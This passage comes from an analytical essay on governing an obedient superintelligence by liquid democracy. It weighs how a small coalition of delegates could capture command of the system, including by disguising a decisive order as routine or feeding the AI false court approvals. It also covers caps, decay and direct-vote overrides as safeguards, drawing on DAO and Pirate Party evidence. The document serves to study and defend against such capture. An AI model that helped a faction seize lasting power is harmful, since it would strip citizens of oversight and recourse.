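The coalition's own members would have reason to worry too. Once the coalition no longer needed anyone's votes or labour, 31 of its 60 members could outvote and remove the other 29, and then 16 of the 31 could do the same to the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect something similar after a coup, because a leader with loyal AI systems could replace even close allies. Delegates who understood this might refuse to join, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that a coalition would hold together.

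### How the deployments differ from this case

No deployment combined one vote per person with binding results and immediate, irreversible effects.

| | Result | Votes | Can people reverse it? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Party's federal platform | Advisory | One per member | Yes, at a convention | After a convention |
| DAOs on Ethereum | Often binding | By tokens | Sometimes, but money may be gone | Often automatically after the vote |
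| Internet Computer | Binding, except for motions | By locked tokens | Usually, by a later vote | As soon as a majority of all votes supports it |
| Obedient superintelligence | Binding | One per citizen | Perhaps not | Perhaps within minutes |

Some of these differences would make capture harder. Justin Sun got a large block of Steem's tokens by buying the company that held them. Nobody could get personal votes that way, although people could still pay for delegations. Citizens would probably also pay closer attention than most token holders do.

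Other differences would make capture easier. No party convention could overrule the delegates in command of a superintelligence. If those delegates ordered it to prevent anyone from building a copy, citizens couldn't move to one as Steem's users did.

Liquid democracy has hardly any record in government either. Demoex, a party in the Swedish town of Vallentuna, bound its councillor to follow members' online votes from 2002 to about 2014. According to Rutt, the council approved six of the party's 33 proposals, with changes. The Net Party in Argentina and Flux in Australia, both mentioned by Gölz and colleagues, promised that their members of parliament would follow liquid-democracy votes, but neither party won a seat. Even if they had, the other members could have outvoted them.

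### Why restraint at low stakes is weak evidence

The Pirate Party's super-voters reversed fewer results than they could have. Even if this was entirely due to deliberate restraint, it is weak evidence of how delegates who could command a superintelligence would behave.

The threat of recall deters delegates only if they expect another ballot that matters. A coalition that planned to disable recall would have nothing to fear from it, so delegates who had behaved well for years because of recall could behave differently on the decisive vote.

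The Pirates also never had the opportunity. Davidson and colleagues think that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. They conclude that removing such chances could prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get around the safeguards. But opportunism also makes a delegate's record in an advisory vote very weak evidence of what the same person would do with a real chance of lasting power.

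The sample is also small, with only 38 people on the party's federal platform ever having more than 100 delegations. Even if all of them were honest, we couldn't rule out that about one such delegate in 13 would abuse their power at stakes as low as the Pirates'. At that rate (7.6 per cent), there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding no one willing to do so among 38 delegates (0.924³⁸ ≈ 0.05). A superintelligence would also attract people who would never have collected votes in a small party.

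High stakes might make some delegates more careful. One reader of *By Strong Default* noted that democracies have had atomic bombs for decades and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first ones, didn't try to take over. This is fair evidence that people with access to enormous power often don't seize it. But someone who seized a bomb would still need police, officials and workers to cooperate in running the country, whereas a superintelligence might replace them.

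If capture were permanent, it would also need to succeed only once, so a system that stopped nearly every attempt would still not be safe enough. Suppose coalitions made ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded within ten years would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This figure holds only if attempts are independent and citizens learn nothing from the failures. A single exposed plot might well lead citizens to change the rules, so the true risk could be much lower.

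### Parliaments also place majorities in few hands

Estonia has roughly a million eligible voters and a parliament of 101 members, so 51 people can pass an ordinary law if everyone attends. That is only slightly more than the 44 delegates in the example. Estonia's citizens also have to wait for an election to remove their representatives, whereas delegators can withdraw their votes at any time. The 44 delegates needn't have captured the superintelligence if 51 members of parliament who can pass a law haven't captured the state.

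Rutt argues that liquid democracy would spread power more widely, because lobbyists in the United States would have to influence millions of delegates instead of 535 members of Congress. He is right that power would spread, but he overstates how much, because lobbyists would concentrate on the delegates with the most votes. If a million delegates shared the votes in proportion to 1/rank, the top 750 or so would hold half, which is more people than there are in Congress but far fewer than millions.

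The comparison with parliaments is a good answer to objections to small majorities as such. It is less useful as an answer to concerns about capture, because a parliamentary majority can't do much by itself. Courts can strike down its laws, and officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior officials refused to carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. An obedient superintelligence wouldn't refuse unless someone had designed it to. If it obeyed the Estonian parliament, those 51 members would be about as dangerous as the 44 delegates, so replacing delegation with elections would not remove the problem.

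Liquid democracy adds two difficulties. First, a delegate can rise from obscurity in a week, whereas journalists can follow 101 members of parliament for years. Second, voting weights vary by subject and from day to day. A coalition without a majority on most questions could therefore wait for a dull order on which few people vote directly, or present its order under a technical heading where its members hold many delegations.

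### Direct votes on momentous orders

Delegators can override their delegates on momentous decisions by voting directly. Suppose a third of the 600,000 delegators in the invented electorate vote directly on an order about the voting rules, and every delegate loses the same proportion of votes. The decisive coalition then grows from 44 delegates to about 390. If 100,000 of the people who usually take no part also vote, a majority would need almost all of the 1,000 delegates. Citizens could therefore end the leading delegates' control without recalling any delegations, as long as they recognised the order as momentous.

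There is some reason to expect that they would, since Indexed Finance's members came back at the last minute to save their treasury after someone had warned them. A coalition would know this and would try to make its order look routine. The defence is strong against an open attempt to abolish recall, but weak against a routine-looking order, such as one to update the software that checks voters' identities.

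### Orders the system could refuse

A superintelligence could also protect the vote itself by refusing any order that changed who may vote or took away the right of recall. If it reliably refused such orders, the capture argument would fail at its fourth step, however many votes the coalition held. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar rules. They want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and they want armed forces to divide control over military AI systems so that no one person commands enough of them to stage a coup.

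The rule is hard to write. An order that takes the vote away from a tenth of the population is an easy case, but a new identity check might exclude thousands of honest people or stop a real fraud, and a shorter voting period might be a convenience or a way to pass orders before anyone notices. If the rule covers only explicit changes to the right to vote, a coalition could get around it by cutting off communications in areas that oppose it. The system would have to refuse most orders about schools, newspapers and telephones if the rule covered anything that might affect a vote. Davidson and colleagues also point out that AI systems often have less context than people and that someone might feed them false information. For example, a coalition could falsely tell the system that a court had approved its order.

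The refusal would also have to cover changes to the system. Otherwise the coalition could order it to build a successor without the rule, and then hand command to the successor.

Someone must also decide whether citizens may ever change the rule. If an ordinary majority can change it, the coalition will do that first. If nobody can, any mistake becomes permanent, a danger that *By Strong Default* raises about any AI system built to protect democracy against everyone. A more workable arrangement might allow changes only by a large majority of direct votes, confirmed by a second vote months later. Even then, whoever wrote the rule would have decided in advance which majorities count.

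The people who write the system's rules would probably be a small group at an AI company or a government agency, where Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups test whether a system keeps to its rules, and that auditors examine its training data and code for hidden loyalties. Rutt argues that the first question must be who governs the voting platform, and warns that a badly governed one would be "a more efficient capture mechanism than the system it replaces". Citizens could check the platform and the system's refusal rules more easily if both were public, but they would have to do so before first giving the system an order, while they could still refuse to use it.

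## Caps on how many votes a delegate may carry

A cap on the number of votes each delegate may carry is easier to write, and easier for citizens to check, than a rule about which orders a superintelligence should refuse. Under a cap, a coalition needs more members to win. How many more depends on what the system does with votes above the cap and how easily delegates and their followers can get around it.

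### What a cap has to specify

A cap can be a fixed number of votes or a share of the total. If no delegate may cast more than 1 per cent of the votes, a majority requires at least 51 delegates. With a cap of 0.1 per cent, it requires at least 501. If the cap is a share, the designers must also choose whether to base it on the number of citizens or the number of votes cast, which isn't known until voting closes.

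They also have to decide whether votes that arrive through chains count towards the limit. If only direct delegations count, a delegate can stay within the limit and still receive all the votes that their followers have collected. If every vote counts, a delegate can exceed the limit because of someone else's decision. Suppose the limit is 7,000, Bob carries 6,000 votes, and Alice, who carries 3,000, delegates to him. Bob is now 2,000 votes over the limit. The system could discard the excess votes, return them to the people who delegated them, or pass them to those people's second choices. It could also refuse Alice's delegation and require her to choose someone else.

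Unless everyone's vote shrinks equally, the system also needs a rule for choosing which 2,000 votes are extra. Ford describes the same difficulty in the single transferable vote, a method for electing several candidates from ranked ballots. When a candidate has more votes than they need, the surplus goes to the next choices on the ballots. If officials take the surplus from the top of the pile, they favour the second choices of people who voted late. If they draw ballots at random, a recount can produce a different result. Some versions avoid both problems by passing on the same fraction of every ballot. In Ford's example, four people vote for a candidate who needs only three votes, so a quarter of each vote is passed on. Under a cap of 7,000, this method would leave a delegate who had 80,000 votes with about 9 per cent of each follower's vote, and the other 91 per cent would go elsewhere.

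A first-come, first-served rule would be simpler but easy to abuse. A delegate's opponents could fill the 7,000 places early and withdraw just before voting closed, after the delegate's real supporters had chosen other delegates.

Passing votes to a second choice requires ranked lists of delegates, like those the Bavarian Pirates used. LiquidFeedback's developers decided against such lists. The Liquid Democracy Journal reports that adding them would always break some of the software's mathematical properties.

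### A cap of 7,000 votes

In the invented electorate of a million citizens, 700,000 votes count, and the 44 most popular of 1,000 delegates hold a majority. A cap of 1 per cent of these votes, or 7,000, affects only the top 11 delegates. Together they carry about 242,000 votes, about 165,000 more than the 77,000 the cap allows them.

| What the system does with the 165,000 votes | Votes counted | Delegates in the decisive coalition |
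|---|---|---|
| There is no cap | 700,000 | 44 |
| Discards them | 535,000 | about 124 |
| Returns them, and half of the owners vote | 617,000 | about 207 |
| Returns them, and all of the owners vote | 700,000 | about 345 |
| Passes them to the most popular delegates with room | 700,000 | 51 |
| Spreads them evenly over the other 989 delegates | 700,000 | about 223 |

Discarding the votes nearly triples the size of the coalition, which makes a plot harder to keep secret. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would rise from 36 per cent with 44 members to 71 per cent with 124.

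But discarding votes can also make the less popular side win. Suppose 80,000 people delegate to one person who opposes an order, and 35,000 delegate to five people who support it, 7,000 to each. With a cap of 7,000 votes per delegate, the opponents lose by 7,000 votes to 35,000 because they all trusted the same person. Swierczek argued that this kind of rule, which cancels the weight of delegating members, would undermine "one man, one vote".

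Passing the excess votes to people's second choices avoids that injustice, but it can undo most of the cap's effect. If those second choices are nearly as popular as the first, the excess fills up the next delegates on the list, and 51 delegates hold a majority, only seven more than without the cap. The cap works far better when second choices are spread widely, but the system can't make people choose obscure delegates.

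Returning the votes seems the fairest of these rules, since everyone keeps a vote they can use. But it works well only if people notice that their vote has come back and cast it.

A much lower cap would guarantee a larger coalition but affect far more people. With a cap of 700 votes, about 347,000 votes would be above it, almost half of all those cast. The cap must also be high enough for the delegates to carry everyone. The 1,000 delegates in the example have 601,000 votes, including their own, so a cap of 600 would leave at least 1,000 votes without a delegate, however well the system spread them.

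### Two ways round the limit

A popular delegate can evade a cap by spreading followers over allies. Someone with 80,000 followers needs 11 allies to keep all the votes under a cap of 7,000, and the 11 delegates above the limit could do the same with 29 allies between them. The record would then list 73 delegates instead of 44, but the same 44 people would give the instructions. The delegates who recruit allies would take some risk, because an ally who holds 7,000 votes can refuse to cooperate or expose the plan. A cap therefore divides power a little even when delegates evade it.

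Followers can also vote directly and copy their delegate's ballot. If all 165,000 people above the limit do this, the coalition of 44 regains its majority. If half do and the rest don't vote, the coalition needs 74 delegates, and if only a quarter do, it needs 96.

Copying also hides the coalition. Citizens checking the official record would see 165,000 direct voters and 11 delegates with 7,000 votes each, and would calculate that a majority required about 345 delegates. An auditor might notice that thousands of people always voted the same way as one delegate, but those people might simply agree with the delegate.

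### The developers' objection

LiquidFeedback's developers made this their main argument against any restriction on delegation. *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (2014), a book by Behrens, Kistner, Nitsche and Swierczek, treats delegating as automatically copying someone else's ballot, which people can also do without the software. In its example, Alice has 30 delegations, 20 of which apply only if she votes herself. If she delegates to Bob through the system, she gives him 11 votes, including her own. If she instead phones Bob, asks how he will vote and votes the same way, she adds 31 votes to his side.

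According to the book, people will go further when restrictions make them lose votes. Alice might give Bob her password. People with technical skills might write programs that copy ballots automatically, which would put everyone else at a disadvantage and make the delegations invisible. Gölz and colleagues rejected caps for this reason, arguing that pushing delegations outside the system would leave super-voters as powerful as before and only reduce transparency. They instead asked people to name two delegates voluntarily.

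Committed followers can do what the objection describes, but it takes effort. A delegator acts once, whereas someone who copies ballots has to act on every order. If copying a ballot took 20 seconds, a hundred orders a day would take 33 minutes. Many followers would do it for a few orders they cared about and ignore the rest.

Members of Proof of Humanity, a DAO that gives each registered person one vote, had this argument in 2022 while discussing *HIP-63 Quadratic Delegations on the DAO Snapshot*, a proposal to make delegated votes count for less. One side maintained that nobody could automate copying, because each voter has to sign every new vote with a private key, and the signature covers only that specific proposal and choice. The other side expected people to use several addresses, sign in advance or run copy-voting programs. A supporter of the change replied on the DAO's forum that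 all of this takes some effort, while collecting delegations took almost none. An organiser could prepare 200 wallets that already delegated to him, give them to newcomers as he registered them, and never need to contact those people again.

A cap would hurt that organiser badly, since his followers hardly know they are following him. But the signatures give less protection than their defenders thought, because a program can sign for followers who hand over their private keys, as the developers expected Alice to hand over her password. A system could require each voter to prove in person that they were present, but this would also burden honest voters.

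Evidence from DAOs suggests that the effort of voting matters. *Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* compares DAOs that adopted delegation with others and finds that delegation raised participation, especially on complex, urgent or operational proposals. If people needed delegation most for those proposals, they would probably be least willing to copy ballots on them. In the long term, delegation also made voting power more concentrated and new and active voters less engaged.

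This matters for capture because a coalition would probably present its order as dull and technical. Passive followers are its best source of votes on such an order, and a cap would remove many of those votes. The coalition could still ask its followers to vote by hand this once, and many loyal followers would. But it would have to urge up to 165,000 people to vote for a change to the identity-checking software, and someone would likely ask why the change mattered so much.

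### Fitting delegations under a limit

If people name several possible delegates, a program can try to satisfy the cap without discarding any votes. It chooses one of the named delegates for each delegator, as in Gölz and colleagues' system, but no one may end up with more votes than the cap allows. *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy* (Dey, Maiti and Sharma, 2020) studies how hard this is.

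A small case illustrates the difficulty. Six people use a cap of three votes. A and B vote directly, and the others name these people:

- C names A and B.
- D names only C.
- E names only A.
- F names A and B.

E's vote has to go to A, who then has two votes while B has one. If the program gives F's vote to B because B has fewer, A and B each have one free place left, but C needs two because C also brings D's vote. The program should instead give F's vote to A and C's two votes to B, which puts both at exactly three.

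C and F each name two people, so there are only four combinations to check. With 300 such delegators, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, too many for any computer to check one by one. Dey and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that solves every case is very unlikely to exist. The problem is still NP-complete when only three people vote directly, and also when the cap is three votes and nobody names, or is named by, more than three people.

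The proof for three direct voters starts from another hard problem, finding two routes through a network that never meet. Suppose the three voters already have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 votes, and the cap is 1,700. Two blocks of delegators, one of 1,000 and one of 500, must still be assigned. The larger block fits only with the first voter, so the smaller one must go to the second. Both blocks can reach these voters only through the same 100 intermediaries, each of whom must pass all their votes to one person. If the two routes share an intermediary, both blocks end up with the same voter and break the cap. Staying within the cap therefore requires finding two separate routes, which is as hard as the original problem.

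Dey and colleagues also identify easier cases. If only 20 people name a second delegate, there are about a million combinations to check, however large the electorate is. If votes can be split into fractions, linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds the arrangement with the lowest maximum. Gölz and colleagues also solved typical networks without trouble in their simulations. A cap is therefore unlikely to fail because of computing time. A more serious problem arises when too many people name only the same popular delegate. No arrangement can then meet the cap, and the system must discard or return some votes.

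LiquidFeedback's developers object to treating delegations as a fixed network. In *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2021) cite Dey and colleagues as an example of work that looks at a single decision. They argue that such work leaves out how often people along a chain vote themselves, and Nitsche and Grossi later made the same point. The developers add that chains become shorter when an important issue brings out more voters. They also expect delegators to watch their delegates and adjust their delegations over many decisions.

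A delegation doesn't reveal how many votes a delegate will finally cast. A cap should therefore apply when votes are counted, after direct votes have broken up the delegation chains. Otherwise it will penalize delegates for votes they would never have carried. But adjusting over many decisions is of little help if a single decision can make all later ones worthless.

### Ford's reward for spreading votes

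Ford suggests giving people a reason to avoid creating large weights, rather than forbidding them. His idea comes from quadratic voting, in which a voter spends tokens equal to the square of the number of votes cast for an option, so two votes take four tokens. If a delegator splits a vote equally among *m* delegates, each receives 1/√*m* of a vote. A delegator who names four people gives each of them half a vote, so the group receives two votes. Ford notes that a celebrity whose followers name nobody else would need twice as many followers to match that group's total.

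The bonus keeps growing if people can name more delegates. In the last column of the table, the members of a bloc all split their votes the same way, while everyone else among the 700,000 has a single vote.

| Delegates named | Each receives | Together they receive | Bloc needed to outvote everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 350,001 people |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | about 290,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | about 233,000 |
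| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | about 64,000 |

The rule would let 9 per cent of the voters defeat the other 91 per cent if everyone in the smaller group named the same hundred delegates. A well-organised movement could give its members a list of names, and the hundred delegates could all take instructions from one leader. A citizen who voted alone, or trusted only one person, would have a tenth of the influence of a member of the movement. Ford wants to prevent accidental dictators, but this formula could help someone who set out to become one, because voters gain influence by naming more delegates, whether or not those delegates are independent.

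If everyone named the same number of delegates, the advantage would disappear, but people who have few contacts or prefer to vote directly would probably name fewer. A limit of four names would keep the advantage to a factor of two, but a third of the voters could still outvote the rest.

Ford warns about collusion in ordinary quadratic voting. In his example, Eve has four tokens, which buy her two votes. If she instead pays four indifferent voters one token each to cast one vote for her, she gets four votes, and she can recover the cost by selling the use of her own tokens in the same way. He recommends voting systems in which voters can't prove how they voted, so that buyers can't check whether they got the votes they paid for. This would do little against a bloc whose members cooperate willingly. Ford offers quadratic delegation as a possibility in a preliminary paper and leaves detailed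 analysis to later work.

### What organisations have tried

Proof of Humanity adopted a different square-root rule, which works as a soft cap. Its *Delegations Suspended* reports that the board had first suspended delegation by three votes to two and asked members to choose between full delegation, a quadratic version and direct democracy. Under the quadratic version, a delegate casts the square root of the number of votes they receive, so a delegate with 100 delegations casts 10 votes on top of their own. According to Proof of Humanity's record of a preliminary poll in September 2022, members backed the proposal by 255 votes to 201, and Glen Weyl, one of the inventors of quadratic voting, liked the idea. Members then passed the proposal by 586 to 244.

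The rule greatly reduces the weight of super-voters. In the invented electorate, the most popular delegate would have about 283 delegated votes instead of 80,000. But all 600,000 delegators together would have only about 17,500 votes, so the 100,000 people who voted directly would decide nearly everything. Delegates could no longer capture the system through delegated votes alone, because most of those votes would not count.

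This rule also rewards organised blocs. If the leading delegate's 80,000 followers spread themselves evenly over 1,000 allies, the group would have almost 9,000 delegated votes instead of 283.

greenlucid (2022), in *Legitimize and Lock Delegations*, objected that the change would end the principle of one person, one vote, and proposed a rule that delegated votes always count in full unless 75 per cent of voters agree to change it. The square-root rule had the support of 70.6 per cent, so it would have failed under that requirement. A later proposal in Proof of Humanity sought to repeal the rule, complaining that it left some members' votes uncounted and had helped to make the DAO ungovernable. The DAO was also in the middle of a split, so its troubles are weak evidence about the rule itself.

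No party or DAO appears to have imposed a hard cap on a delegate's total votes and published the results. Cosmos Hub's *Validator Vote Power Cap* proposes one for that blockchain, whose operators, called validators, vote with the tokens that holders delegate to them. No validator could cast more than a fixed share of the delegated voting power, such as 3 per cent. Validators' own tokens and holders' direct votes would still count in full, so holders who dislike the cap's effect could recover their whole vote by casting it themselves.

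Cardano, another blockchain, does not limit how many votes a delegate can carry. Its *DRep Voting Power Concentration* cites an analysis that found voting power becoming more concentrated, though still much less so than in many DAOs, and recommends studying remedies before the problem becomes severe. One good reason to act early is that delegates above a proposed limit can vote against it with all the votes they would lose. In the invented electorate, the 11 delegates with more than 7,000 votes each cast 35 per cent of the total. If adopting a cap required a two-thirds majority, they could block it by themselves.

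## Decay along delegation chains and direct votes that override them

Decay reduces a vote's weight each time it is delegated, so a delegate gains little voting power from people at the far end of a long chain. Unlike a cap, decay needs no rule for deciding which of a delegate's votes are over the limit. Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues call such a system viscous democracy, because votes flow through it less freely than in liquid democracy (*Viscous Democracy for Social Networks*, 2011).

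### How a vote shrinks

A vote that travels *k* steps counts as α to the power *k*, where α (alpha) is the share of a vote that remains after each step. With α = 0.8, a vote counts as 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three. A delegate's weight is their own vote plus what remains of the votes that reach them. At α = 1 the system is ordinary liquid democracy, and near 0 only direct votes count.

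Boldi and colleagues wanted a vote's weight to reflect trust, because people have many weak ties online and someone who trusts a delegate may know nothing about that delegate's own delegate. The next table shows what happens to a delegate with 100 delegators, depending on how the votes arrive.

| α | All 100 delegate directly | Ten organisers, each with nine followers | One chain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
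| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 97.2 | 43.5 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 66.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 28.5 | just under 2 |

At α = 0.8, a single chain cannot give a delegate more than five votes, however long it is. But a celebrity loses only a fifth of the votes that followers delegate directly, so someone with 80,000 such followers keeps 64,000. To limit the power of celebrities, Boldi and colleagues also proposed that people could delegate only to their direct contacts on the social network. They hoped this would make advertising useless, but admitted that a candidate could accept strangers as contacts in exchange for their votes.

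*Liquid FM* (2015), which applies viscous democracy to music recommendations, points out that decay also removes the need to forbid delegation loops, since a vote passed around a loop shrinks towards zero. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) adds a penalty for long chains to a system in which people split their votes, so that delegations can settle into a state where nobody wants to change them.

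### Who gains and who loses from decay

Decay works well against super-voters whose weight comes from chains. In Gölz and colleagues' model, each delegator names one person at random. If four fifths of a million people delegate, only about 12 delegate directly to the first person, but chains raise that person's average weight to about 67,700. Decay with α = 0.8 cuts this average to about 7,700, because the weight then grows as the number of people to the power 0.64 instead of 0.8. The first person's share of the votes counted drops from nearly 7 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

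Decay reduces concentration much less when delegations are direct, because it cuts every delegate's weight in the same proportion. In the invented electorate of a million citizens, if all 600,000 delegators are one step from their delegates and α = 0.8, the votes counted fall from 700,000 to 580,000, and the decisive coalition grows only from 44 delegates to 52. Even if every delegated vote had travelled three steps, the coalition would grow only to about 80.

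Delegators also count for less than people who vote directly. A delegate with 100 direct followers casts 81 votes, so 82 direct voters can outvote these 101 people. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) recommends decay for tasks such as group predictions, but concedes that it departs from "one person, one vote" and may not suit democracies in which equal votes are essential. People who have no time to vote and know nobody prominent lose the most. Delegators can recover their full vote by voting directly and copying their delegate's ballot, as they can under a cap.

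The value of α can also decide who wins. Suppose X has ten direct followers, while Y has two, each of whom has eight followers. At α = 0.9, Y has about 16 votes and X has 10. At α = 0.5, they are tied with 6 votes each. At α = 0.2, X has 3 votes and Y has about 2. If X and Y lead opposite sides, whoever sets α can choose the result, so the system would have to fix α before anyone knew the delegations.

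### Decay and accuracy

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether decay makes a group more likely to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. They simulated networks of 100 voters who delegated to more competent neighbours, tried 21 values of α, and estimated the group's accuracy from 1,000 votes at a time. If the average voter was right less than half the time, no decay was usually best. With more competent voters, the best value of α was often between 0 and 0.5. The researchers conclude that decay can improve accuracy by as much as 10 to 20 per cent.

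In one of their examples, A is at the end of a chain of five people, and B and C have one delegator each. Without decay, A has five of the nine votes and decides alone. Once α falls below about 0.85, B and C together outweigh A, so any two of the three can outvote the third. If A is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent, the group's accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent. If B and C are usually wrong, the same change makes the group less accurate.

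Decay helps for the same reason as in the jury theorem, because it lets more independent judgements affect the result. When the best α is close to 0, the best rule in the simulation is in effect to ignore delegations and count only the people who vote. That may suit a forecasting team, but it would exclude most citizens from decisions about what a superintelligence should do. Armstrong and colleagues leave for later work the questions that have no right answer. They found similar results on seven real networks, though some of these are not networks of people, such as a group of 62 dolphins and the nervous system of a worm.

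### Expected voting weight

Grossi and Nitsche argue that delegation chains need no extra decay because overrides already weaken them. Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, so he is defending a design he helped create. He and Grossi made the argument in June 2025 and developed it with four co-authors in *Power in Liquid Democracy* in August 2026.

They start from the fact that a delegate receives a vote only if its owner doesn't cast it and nobody in between votes either. Suppose each person relies on their delegation with probability *p* and otherwise votes directly. A vote that is *d* steps away then reaches the delegate with probability *p* to the power *d*. The delegate's expected voting weight, meaning the average number of votes they cast when they vote, is

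E = 1 + Σ *p*^*dᵢ*

where the sum covers everyone whose delegation leads to the delegate and *dᵢ* is each person's distance. Without loops, this is the formula for decay with *p* in place of α, so the earlier table also gives expected weights. At *p* = 0.5, a delegate with 100 direct followers expects to cast 51 votes, and one at the end of a chain of 100 expects to cast just under two. In Grossi and Nitsche's own example, 10,000 direct delegations give an expected weight of 5,001, while a chain of the same length gives about two.

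PageRank, the measure behind Google's early search rankings, needs a small correction for loops because it counts a vote again every time it comes round. In a loop of two people with *p* = 0.8, it would give each member a weight of 5. The 2026 paper counts a vote only the first time it reaches someone, so each member has an expected weight of 1.8, which is their own vote plus four fifths of the other's.

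The formulas match, but decay removes part of a vote from the count, whereas an override returns the whole vote to its owner, who casts it. If a fifth of the delegators in the invented electorate vote directly, the leading delegates lose as much weight as they would under decay with α = 0.8. However, the number of votes counted stays at 700,000, and the decisive coalition grows from 44 delegates to about 130, compared with 52 under decay.

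Zhang and Grossi reach a similar conclusion about chains in an earlier paper, also called *Power in Liquid Democracy*, using a version of the Banzhaf index. In their example, a side needs three of four votes to win, and a coin toss decides whether each person takes part. If three people delegate directly to the fourth, the fourth decides the result whenever at least two of them take part, which happens half of the time. If the four form a chain instead, the person at the end decides the result only when the two nearest people take part, which happens a quarter of the time. Those two people have as much power as the delegate, since the delegate can't reach three votes without both of them.

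### Do chains limit power?

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that transitive delegation limits power and direct delegations are the more likely source of lasting concentration. They also warn that restricting chains could backfire. Suppose a nurse delegates to a colleague, the colleague to a union representative, and the representative to a famous doctor. At *p* = 0.5, the nurse's vote reaches the doctor one time in eight. The colleague and the representative can also change their delegations if the doctor behaves badly. If the rules forbid chains or penalize each step, the nurse may delegate straight to the doctor, who would then receive the vote half the time.

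This is a serious objection to decay, because the nurse's vote keeps more weight if it goes directly to the doctor. But it depends on how people would respond, and neither paper has data on that. The nurse might instead leave the vote with the colleague, who would cast it or let it lapse. Delegates in DAOs became super-voters even though they can't pass votes on, which fits the warning. However, token holders choose from lists that often put the most popular delegates first, which could also explain the concentration.

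The comparison of 100 direct followers with a chain of 100 also leaves out the votes that a delegate receives only because of chains. If every delegator in Gölz and colleagues' model overrides half of the time, the first person's expected weight is still about 280, compared with about 7 from the 12 direct followers alone. Li and Pournaras likewise attribute the most severe concentration in their simulations to transitive delegation, because delegates pass their votes to still more popular delegates. Real delegation chains branch, so a delegate at the root of a large tree can have many votes even if each branch contributes few.

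### When people rarely vote directly

As *p* approaches 1, overrides become rare and the expected weight returns to the full number of delegated votes. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) states this limit and adds that a chain is guaranteed to contribute no more than one extra vote only if people vote directly at least half of the time. Citizens with a hundred orders a day to vote on would vote directly far less often. If they voted directly on two of them, *p* would be 0.98, and a delegate with ten organisers and their ninety followers would cast, on average, 97 of a possible 101 votes.

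The Pirate Party's members seem to have voted directly about as rarely. Kling and colleagues found that the median user who had ever delegated cast 42 votes, on 0.6 per cent of the platform's 6,517 initiatives. Many of these users weren't members for the whole period, but even if the median user had been present for only a tenth of the initiatives, they would have voted on about 6 per cent of those. At that rate, the delegate with ten organisers would still expect to cast about 90 votes.

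Both papers by Grossi and Nitsche also assume that people decide independently whether to vote directly. If 100 direct followers each decide by tossing a coin, the delegate's weight will usually be between 41 and 61. But people follow the same news. Suppose all 100 vote directly on the half of orders that make headlines and on none of the others. The delegate's weight still averages 51, but it is 101 on every order that doesn't make headlines.

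For a chain, the change is even greater. When 100 people decide independently, almost no votes reach the end of the chain, because someone nearly always interrupts it. If they all ignore the same orders, nobody interrupts the chain on those orders and every vote gets through, which raises the average weight at the end from just under two to 51. The steep decline with distance therefore depends on people overriding at different times.

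Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that giving everyone the same probability is a simplification, and the appendix to their 2025 paper lets each person have a different one. Neither paper considers what happens if people's absences coincide. This may matter little for their purpose, since they propose expected weight as an indicator of sustained power, for which an average over many issues is suitable. But expected weight is a poor guide to a single decisive order, because a coalition would choose an order on which its weight was far above average.

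An organisation could make the measure more useful by using past ballots to calculate it separately for each type of order. If delegators override on 30 per cent of orders about hospitals but only 1 per cent of orders about identity-checking software, citizens should worry more about the software. A coalition could use the same figures to choose where to hide its order.

### Would people override when the stakes are high?

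Grossi and Nitsche write that important decisions bring out more voters, but offer no data. The assumption is reasonable, since in many countries more people vote in national elections than in local ones. Indexed Finance's members also turned out to vote when their treasury was under threat.

Facebook's vote of April 2009 is less encouraging, because the protesters' concern did not spread to most users. Boldi and colleagues report that thousands of users had petitioned against terms that gave the company too many rights over what they posted. Facebook let its roughly 200 million active users vote on new terms, but only about 600,000, or 0.3 per cent, did.

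If only 0.3 per cent of delegators responded to a dangerous order, as in the Facebook vote, overrides would be useless. About 25,000 of the coalition's delegators have to switch sides to defeat its 60 delegates in the invented electorate, and at Facebook's rate only about 1,100 would. Many more would surely respond to an order they understood, because command of a superintelligence matters far more than a website's terms of use, and citizens who disliked the result couldn't leave as Facebook users can by closing their accounts. But a coalition would want its order to look like a change to terms of use, and the Facebook vote is better evidence of how people would respond to an order like that.

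### Decay, expiry and override compared

The three remedies take votes away from delegates in different circumstances. In the last column of the table, each delegate in the invented electorate loses a fifth of the votes delegated to them.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves in place | Who has to act | Decisive coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Votes that arrive through chains | Most of the weight of delegates with direct followers | Nobody | 52 |
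| Expiry | Delegations whose owners neglect them | Delegations that owners renew without thinking | Delegators, every few months | 52 |
| Override | Delegations on orders that people notice | Delegations on orders that people miss | Delegators, before the vote closes | about 130 |

The figure for expiry assumes that lapsed votes leave the total and that every delegate loses the same proportion of its votes. On the Internet Computer, lapsed votes did leave the total, but DFINITY lost so few followers on motions that its share rose. If the owners of lapsed votes came back and voted, expiry would reduce a delegate's share as much as override does.

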